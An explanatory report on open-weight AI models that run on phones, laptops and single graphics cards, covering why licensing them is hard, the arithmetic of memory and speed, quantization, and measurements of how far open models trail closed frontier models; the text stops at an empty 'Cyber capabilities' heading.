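# Open-weight AI models on consumer hardware and the problem of licensing them

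## What open weights are and why they are hard to license

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer has published as a file anyone can download. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own machine, change it and share it without the developer's involvement or knowledge. Some open-weight models need a data center, while others run on consumer hardware, meaning the phones, laptops and single graphics cards that individuals can buy.

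Governments have begun to consider whether the most powerful AI models should require official permission, and open-weight models are a difficult case. In October, Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that draft Chinese rules could require approval before some of the country's most capable models are exported. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Whether to require permission was still unsettled in the United States in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

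### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units joined in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The developer sets them by training the model, which means running examples through the network and using an algorithm to adjust the numbers a little when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file of numbers, and a copy of the file works as well as the original.

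Inference means running a trained model to get answers. It requires the weights, some deployment code and a machine with enough memory and speed, but not the training data or the developer's training hardware.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to remove its safeguards, the measures that make it refuse or fail at dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues judge that safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model. They add that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to try, so the concern is the few who have both.

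### From closed to fully open

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service, such as a chat application or an interface for other companies' software. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that the US company Thinking Machines Lab released one such model, Inkling, in July 2026.

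A fully open-source model comes with the materials needed to recreate it. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, with the training data, the code and copies saved partway through training. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the family ranges from a model for smartwatches to one with 375 billion parameters. Smaller research models are also released this way. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

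Many people call any model they can download "open source". The G7's digital and technology ministers tried to clarify the terms in 2026 with a non-binding text, *G7 Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, which sorts models into four tiers of openness. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* then applied the tiers to 68 models that the analyst firm had surveyed in May.

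| Tier | What the developer releases | Terms of use | Models in RedMonk's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (outside the G7 tiers) | No weights | Set by the developer's service | 28 |
| Weights available | Weights and deployment code | Restrictions, for example on commercial use | 20 |
| Open weights | Weights and deployment code | Open-source copyright license | 20 |
| Open source | The same, plus training code and either the training data or a detailed description of it | Open-source copyright license | 0 |
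| Open source with open data | The same, with all the training data | Open-source copyright license | 0 |

K2 Horizon came out after the survey, so the two zeros are probably out of date. The differences below the first row matter less to someone drafting a license than to a researcher, because missing training data makes a model hard to reproduce but doesn't stop anyone from running it.

### Two things called a license

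A government license is official permission required to develop, release or use a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed this kind of license in 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes him asking the US Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted the agency to be able to revoke licenses.

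A copyright license sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its model. Apache 2.0, a common one, was written for software. "License" can also mean a government's permission to release a model. *Policy approaches*, from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, mentions a possible rule under which an agency would review and approve "model licenses" before a developer releases weights. That phrase could refer to either kind of license.

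Some copyright licenses restrict how a model can be used, as a regulator might, but most do not. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the terms of Meta's Llama models restrict commercial use above certain numbers of users and forbid using Llama to train competing models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, as they stood in January 2026. It found that 61.4% had permissive copyright licenses (223 models used Apache 2.0) and only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute a model, which Chae and colleagues interpret as leaving no room for later limits on use.

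Copyright may not cover weights at all. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data". Even where a license is binding, Chae and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model often has no practical way to find out who is violating it.

### What a license relies on

Proposals for licensing AI often borrow from the regulation of medicines. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system approval regulation. The regulator sets a minimum amount of testing and bases the license partly or wholly on the results. Aviation authorities certify types of aircraft in a similar way. In both fields, a named company holds the approval and is responsible for the product, and inspectors can examine the same product that the company sells. If something goes wrong, the authority can withdraw its approval, which grounds the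 aircraft or takes the medicine off the shelves.

A closed model fits this pattern fairly well. The developer is known, and testers can examine the model on its servers. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can correct it or switch it off for everyone at once.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has already stored a copy or found one elsewhere keeps a working model. A developer can also publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a law firm's commentary, adds that nobody can limit how often a model runs on someone else's hardware. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the European Union's code of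 practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release and steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards and documentation beforehand.

Outsiders can study published weights more closely than they can study a closed model. But the version somebody runs may be a fine-tuned one that no inspector has seen, and it is not obvious whether a license for the original should cover it. The abstract of Carpenter (2024) lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons medicines-style approval fits AI poorly.

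Regulators also lose an identifiable license holder when a model no longer needs a data center. Most users of a large open-weight model have to rent machines from a cloud company, which has an address and can receive a court order. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* bases its case for regulation on this. It argues that people would have to get an outlawed model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that a US ban can reach all of these, and that the real gap in enforcement is offshore. The argument is sound for models that need a data center but weaker for a model that fits on a laptop, since a person who already has the file needs neither the platform nor the cloud. The original developer may still be known, but the person running the model could be any of millions of private individuals.

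### The dilemma

For models that can run at home, the difficulty takes this form:

1. A license either covers models that run on consumer hardware or exempts them.
2. If it covers them, the state can enforce it only by watching what people download, keep and run on their own machines, and developers who object may move their work abroad.
3. If it exempts them, it stops protecting anyone once the capability it was meant to hold back appears in an exempt model.
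4. The license is therefore either intrusive and easy to escape, or temporary.

Two computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), made an early version of the argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They were discussing a different kind of license, which would let only approved companies build state-of-the-art models. They wrote that malicious developers would ignore it, so a government would have to monitor the data centers where training takes place, and monitor them more strictly as training became cheaper. As evidence of falling costs, they noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard cost 44 times less in 2019 than in 2012. They also cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which took 384 graphics processors 60 days to train. That is about 553,000 processor-hours, or $0.8 million to $2.3 million at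 the cloud prices they cite. They put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers generally pay less. They acknowledged that a license that applied only above some level of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) might be more feasible, but said it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry in a few companies, which would spread the same security flaws across thousands of applications and give the license holders more influence over policy. This is in tension with the claim that nobody could enforce the rule, because an unenforceable rule does not obviously keep competitors out. Both can be true if law-abiding firms comply and malicious ones do not, which seems to be what Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind.

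Events since 2023 have supported parts of the argument and weakened others. Leading systems now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developers at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given date) are still few enough to license. But published weights let a capability spread without anyone having to train a model again, which is faster than waiting for training costs to fall, as Kapoor and Narayanan expected. The delay of a "few years" that they conceded is also more significant than they made it sound, though whether it is worth the trouble depends on what a government does with the time.

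How intrusive enforcement has to be depends on which act requires a license. Enforcing a license to possess or use a model would require inspecting private machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware, because it is physical, can be controlled in ways that software can't. Applying this to consumer hardware would put the controls inside people's own phones and laptops. A license to publish weights is much less intrusive because it applies to the developer before release, when regulators can still question the developer and refuse permission. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise expects controls to work only at the right chokepoints. In the United States, even a license to publish may conflict with free-speech law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear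 whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing regime to include First Amendment protections either way.

The second premise is therefore a much stronger objection to licensing use than to licensing release. For a license on release, the open factual questions are how many capable models come from developers outside the government's reach, whether domestic developers would leave, and how many people still get a model after the main hosting sites remove it.

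The case against exempting models run at home depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to pass from frontier models to open-weight models in general, and then to models small enough for consumer hardware. The first step can be short. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. That was one test of one model, and it doesn't show how long the second step takes, which depends partly on how large a model a private machine can hold and run at a useful speed.

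## Working out what a laptop or phone can run

Which models a device can run depends largely on two figures in its specification, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. The model's weights must fit in memory, and bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory in a second, limits how fast the model can generate text. With these figures and the model's size, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to estimate whether the model will fit and how fast it will run.

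### Memory

The formula for the weights is:

*memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so a billion weights take 2 GB. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces this to 1 GB at 8 bits or 0.5 GB at 4 bits. The table applies the formula to a generic small model for phones, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, according to Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Kimi K3*, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gives that model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, which the company already distributes at 4 bits.

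| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 1,400 GB |

A recent phone has room for a 2 GB model. The largest gaming cards have 32 GB of memory, so the 27-billion-weight model fits on one at 4 bits per weight but not at 16. Kimi K3 would fill 44 of those cards, so it is too large for any consumer machine.

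Programs need somewhat more memory than the formula gives. Google adds 20% to its estimates for everything a program loads along with the weights. With that overhead, its phone model Gemma 4 E4B takes 4.5 GB at 4 bits, more than twice the 2 GB in the table. The overhead explains only part of the difference. The "E4B" in the name stands for 4 billion "effective" weights, which exclude large lookup tables that occupy memory but add little work per word. Google's figures imply that the model stores between seven and eight billion weights in total. A legal threshold based on model size would have to specify whether it refers to effective or stored weights.

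The text being processed also takes up memory. Models handle text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the program keeps intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them at each step. Engineers call this store the KV cache. For Qwen3.8-27B, its size follows from the design that Qwen publishes. Sixteen of the model's 64 layers keep a record of every token. Each of those layers stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) for 4 attention heads, with 256 numbers per head and two bytes per number:

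*2 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes × 16 layers = 65,536 bytes per token*

A conversation of 32,768 tokens therefore adds 2.1 GB. The longest text the model handles without special settings, 262,144 tokens, adds 17.2 GB, which is more than the 4-bit weights take up. Only 16 of the 64 layers use more memory as the text grows, while the other 48 keep a summary of fixed size. If all 64 grew, the longest text would add 69 GB. Gemma 4 saves memory differently. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* describes layers that process only nearby text, interleaved with layers that process all of it.

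### Speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read from memory every weight that the model uses. In a single conversation this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a ceiling:

*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

The GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. Apple's MacBook Pro has 410 GB per second with one version of the M4 Max chip and 153 GB per second with the basic M5. The table gives the resulting ceilings for models at 4 bits, if the machine has enough memory to hold them. The first two models are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. The third uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights per token.

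| Device | Qwen3.8-27B (13.5 GB per token) | Gemma 4 12B (6 GB per token) | Gemma 4 26B A4B (2 GB per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 133 tokens/s | 299 tokens/s | 896 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | 30 tokens/s | 68 tokens/s | 205 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M5 | 11 tokens/s | 26 tokens/s | 77 tokens/s |

Actual speeds are lower, sometimes by a lot, but the ranking seems to hold. A blogger ran three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip for *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026). The 26-billion-weight model generated text fastest. The 12-billion-weight model was slowest, although it takes up less than half as much memory as the 26-billion one.

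Long texts slow a model down because the processor has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. With its full 262,144 tokens in memory, Qwen3.8-27B reads 30.7 GB per token, and the ceiling on the RTX 5090 drops from 133 tokens per second to 58. A model can exceed the ceiling if it produces several tokens each time it reads the weights. To make this possible, Google supplies each Gemma 4 model with a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses together. Google says this does not reduce quality.

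The formula also shows that there is no sharp boundary between models a device can run and models it can't. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, or 52 GB at 4 bits. An owner could leave the file on a solid-state drive and read in the parts as the model needs them. At 10 GB per second, a fast speed for such a drive, each token would take about five seconds and a 1,000-token answer almost an hour and a half. A regulator who wants to know which models can run at home therefore has to decide what speed counts as useful, and that speed is different for a single dangerous instruction than for weeks of automated work.

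### What quantization costs

Quantization works by rounding the weights. The software divides them into small blocks, often of 32, and stores one scale per block and a small whole number per weight. Four bits allow 16 different whole numbers. If a block's scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2, and the program turns it back into 0.2 when the model runs. The rounding errors are small, but together they can change the model's answers. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file of Qwen3.8-27B may be closer to 15 GB than 13.5 GB.

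Anyone who has the weights can round a finished model. Rounding to 8 bits appears to reduce quality only slightly. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8* describes the 8-bit version's scores as nearly identical to the original's. At lower precision, the method of rounding matters more. Google warns that compressing a finished model can degrade its quality, and instead offers versions of Gemma 4 made by quantization-aware training, in which the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate. Google says these versions perform nearly as well as the 16-bit originals. Its smallest phone versions use 2 bits in some layers, which leaves only four possible values per weight.

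These are suppliers' accounts of their own products. Some developers finished training their models at 4 bits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* states that the company ran all its evaluations on the 4-bit version, so the published scores already include any loss of quality from compression. The quality of versions compressed by others can be less certain. FriendliAI's *How this was quantized*, which accompanies a compressed Qwen3.8-27B, reports that the makers checked the output for coherence but ran no benchmark against the original. Anyone assessing a model for a license would want scores for the compressed version that people will use.

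Most owners of gaming cards have to quantize the larger models to run them. When Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* reported that cards with 24 GB or 32 GB could hold the larger models only in quantized form, with some loss of performance. Running a smaller model unquantized usually sacrifices more performance. Gemma 4 26B A4B takes 14.4 GB at 4 bits, while the much smaller E4B takes 17.9 GB at 16 bits. The personal notes *Gemma 4* give their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, as 82.3% and 58.6% respectively. If those scores come from the 16-bit versions, quantization would have to lower the larger model's score by more than 23 points before the smaller one became the better use of the memory.

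### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into separate groups of weights, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. The experts in use and the parts that every token passes through make up under 4% of its weights.

A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer weights and does less arithmetic for each token, but it doesn't need less memory. Google explains that the program has to keep all 26 billion weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B loaded, even though it uses only 4 billion per token, because the next token may need different experts. Such models suit laptops whose processor and graphics chip share a large, fairly slow memory. A gaming card has little memory but high bandwidth, and can run a dense model of similar size at a good speed.

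The loss in quality seems modest. On MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 4 26B A4B scores 82.6% and the dense Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2%, according to the same *Gemma 4* notes. Some of that gap may come from the difference in size. E4B, which uses a similar amount of computation per token to 26B A4B, scores 69.4%.

### Distillation and longer training

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In the simplest version, the developer has the strong model (the teacher) answer many questions and trains the small model (the student) on the answers, often with the reasoning written out. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which provides more information per example than the teacher's chosen token alone. The student needs much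 less memory than the teacher, but it has less room for facts and tends to be weaker on tasks that the teacher's answers did not cover.

A developer can also train a small model on far more text than its size would seem to justify. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swiss team trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and then about 4 trillion more. That is nearly 2,400 tokens per weight, compared with about 240 for the 70-billion-weight model in the same family. A developer who wanted only the best score for a given training budget would probably have chosen a larger model and less text. Training the small one for longer takes more computation at the start but saves memory every time someone runs it. The new version beat its predecessor on nearly every benchmark, although the team also changed the later stages of training,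 so the additional text explains only part of the gain.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly such improvements add up. They compared the prices of running models with similar benchmark scores between April 2024 and late 2025. For open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given score fell about threefold per year after they removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices fell faster for the more capable models, and they suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may be the reasons.

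The memory a given capability needs does not necessarily shrink threefold each year as well, because mixture-of-experts designs lower the price of each token without making the file any smaller. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen, because developers kept releasing larger models that reason at greater length. The newest capabilities still need expensive machines, even though older ones get cheaper to run.

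### The strongest local models in late 2026

The table lists leading models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba for each kind of device. The memory figures for Gemma include Google's 20% allowance, and the figure for Qwen comes from the formula alone.

| Device | Model | Released | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Gemma 4 E4B | April 2026 | 4.5 GB, or 2.5 GB in a special mobile version |
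| Laptop with 16 GB | Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 6.7 GB |
| Laptop with 16 GB | gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Under 16 GB |
| Laptop with more memory | Gemma 4 26B A4B | April 2026 | 14.4 GB |
| Single graphics card | Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 17.5 GB |
| Single graphics card | Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 13.5 GB |

MedGemma 2, a medical model that Google presented on 3 December 2026, is based on Gemma 4 and comes in two sizes. Infobae's *Google lanzó MedGemma 2, una IA médica abierta* (2026) reports that the smaller one takes 4 to 5 GB when compressed and runs offline on phones such as the Pixel 11 Pro and the Samsung Galaxy S26. The same model needs 18 GB at 16 bits, according to Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026), so the phone version depends on quantization.

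*Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B needs at least 16 GB of memory and performs close to the 26-billion-weight model on benchmarks. In the blogger's test, each of the three sizes of Gemma 4 passed between 80 and 84 of the 87 checks that all three completed. They handled routine jobs well, such as calling other software and pulling data out of sentences. Letting a model reason before answering helped with some tasks and hurt others. Reasoning raised E4B's score from five to eight correct database queries out of eight, but the largest model went from ten working functions in 51 seconds to five in 14 minutes. These are one person's tests on one machine, and most of the checks were fairly easy.

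OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is older but suits a laptop because it uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights per token, according to NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview*. OpenAI lists no successor among its releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026. The larger gpt-oss-120b needs a single data-center card with 80 GB of memory.

Qwen3.8-27B is probably the strongest of these models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks from real software projects, Qwen reports 61.7% for it and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released in February 2026. Opus scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 40.0% to 30.8%. The programming comparison somewhat favors Qwen's model, since Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models and used Anthropic's published score for Opus. Qwen also ran the test with a context window of about 256,000 tokens.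 If Qwen used the 16-bit weights, that setup takes around 71 GB of memory, more than twice what the largest gaming card has. A home user would have to compress the weights, the KV cache or both, and might not get the same score.

### What still needs a data center

Laptops can already run small agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps using other software. Google's *Bringing Gemma 4 12B to your Laptop* shows the model writing a program to chart baby names from two text files and running it on the same machine. Longer tasks are harder because the KV cache grows with every step. For agent work, Qwen recommends allowing Qwen3.8-27B up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the final answer, within a window of a million tokens. A full window would need 65.5 GB for the cache alone. Generating even the first 262,144 tokens would take the RTX 5090 about 54 minutes at its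 theoretical maximum speed, and by the end the weights and cache would fill nearly all of its memory.

Copies of a model running in parallel share the weights, but each needs its own cache. Ten copies of Qwen3.8-27B with 32,768 tokens each need 21.5 GB of cache on top of 13.5 GB of weights, which is too much for a 32 GB card. The program the blogger used divides the available window among requests, so four simultaneous requests sharing 16,384 tokens get 4,096 each. A data center gains more from parallel work because it has enough memory for hundreds of conversations and can produce a token for each of them every time it reads the weights. A person can often get a single answer from a model at home, but would probably have to rent machines to run hundreds of agents for days.

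Other programs also use the memory. The blogger's MacBook had 36 GB, but by the later tests other work had left only 6 to 11 GB free, and the two larger models would not run. Buying a machine with more memory is expensive during the current shortage, as data centers compete with phone and computer makers for chips. High prices slow the spread of better hardware, but they don't affect machines people already own, and a rule meant to last should not depend on a shortage.

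### Open-weight models that do not run at home

An open-weight model may be too large to run at home, although discussions of licensing often treat "open-weight" and "runs at home" as one category. According to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August 2026 and those of a 27-billion-weight model two days later. Max has 2.4 trillion weights and needs about 1,200 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, so most of its users depend on a cloud company, while users of the smaller model do not.

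Treating the two categories as one can make home models look more capable than they are. Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), scores close to the leading closed models of that summer on many tests. But Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips (i-SCOOP, *Kimi K3*). Their developers' figures put Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B close together on GPQA Diamond, at 93.5% and 89.2%, but further apart on JobBench, a set of professional work tasks, at 54.3% and 33.4%. An open-weight model's success at such work therefore doesn't show that a model running on a laptop can do it.

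Open weights matter even to people without the data-center hardware that Kimi K3 needs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that the best open models that fit a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Large open-weight models can also help to produce small ones. Anyone who rents enough hardware to run Kimi K3 for a few weeks can use its answers to train a model that fits on a single card.

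## Measuring how far open models trail the frontier

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, researchers pick a score on a test and find the release dates of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The time between those dates is the lag at that score. Because a single result may reflect an unusually early or late release, researchers repeat the comparison at many scores and report an average or a range.

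yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks into one number. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China), scored 51 in June 2026. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. That nine-point difference is a separate measurement, of how much weaker the best open-weight model was on the day.

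The lag also depends on the measurement date. It grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, describes how the engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open-weight models on one fixed version of an index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Most of the models Raschka tracks were two to six months behind at release, when the lag is shortest.

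### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can compare only models of roughly similar ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind, which develops both closed and open-weight models, funded the work and took part in it, as Ho discloses in an accompanying explainer.

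The method resembles the scoring of school exams in which different students answer different questions. Each model has an unknown capability and each question an unknown difficulty. The simplest version of the formula is:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))*

A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. A program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so two models can get scores on the same scale even if they never took the same tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. The ECI uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and each benchmark's curve has its own steepness.

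The resulting scores are mainly useful for comparing models. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

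### Open-weight models of any size

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used the index to compare open-weight models with the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

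The word "significantly" greatly affects the result. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index for each sample. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When they instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the frontier model's, the lag rose to six months.

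Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025. On best estimates, the frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months before its release. But the uncertainty range for its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may be as good as some closed models newer than Gemini 3 Pro, or no better than some older ones.

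To turn months into capability, multiply by the speed of the frontier:

*14 points per year × 4/12 of a year ≈ 4.7 points*

That is about the difference between GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.5, from the following April, which are 4.5 points apart. But Edwards and Emberson measured the gap in points directly and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months. The lenient rule probably explains most of the mismatch, because the stricter figure of six months corresponds to 7 points. Six months or more is the better estimate for someone who wants to know when open-weight models have caught up, rather than when they might have.

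These figures describe the first half of 2026. On 4 November Epoch AI switched the index to a different statistical model, which it expects to estimate uncertainty better. The items in its *Our latest work* from that day to 3 December include no new estimate of the general lag.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

The estimate of a year or less for models that run on a single gaming card comes from a separate 2025 Epoch AI study. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, the study compared these models with the best models of any kind on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index and LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The single-card models trailed by 6 to 12 months. The lag was seven months for the RTX 5090, which the study matched with models of up to 40 billion weights.

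A model of that size fits on the card only after quantization. If the scores came from uncompressed versions, the lag for a home user was somewhat longer. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, which would also make the true lag longer. It considered the result consistent with its earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size, but many other results would also fit a range that wide.

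A rough check with a newer model gives a similar answer. Qwen3.8-27B came out six months after Claude Opus 4.6. By the Qwen developer's figures, it beat Opus 4.6 at programming but not on hard academic questions. It therefore trailed by less than six months at programming and by more than six months on academic questions.

The 2025 study also gives a rough idea of how long a capability takes to pass from large open-weight models to ones that run at home. If home models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months and the best open-weight models trail it by 4 to 6, this seems to take months rather than years. Subtracting one lag from the other would not give a precise figure, because the two studies used different tests and periods.

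### The US government's evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released the month before, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each field equal weight. It committed to the benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them to suit a conclusion. It then estimated each model's capability with the exam formula above.

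DeepSeek's own results made the model look much newer. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The scores show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
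| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Breaking into deliberately vulnerable software | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (mostly not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems at olympiad and doctoral level | 79% | 72% | 74% |
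| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but well behind in the first three rows of the table. CAISI estimated its cyber score from a subset of the tasks, so that figure is less certain than the others. Edwards and Emberson liken their 8-point ECI gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the table also gives a sense of what that gap means in practice.

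CAISI reports the overall result on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. This is close to the lag between open and closed models because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* makes the same national comparison and puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. CAISI is also part of NIST, a US government agency, and the government has an interest in the result. In NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, the commerce secretary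 said the report was "clear that American AI dominates". Fixing the benchmarks in advance is a good protection against bias in the scores, but the choice of benchmarks could still be biased.

### Cyber capabilities

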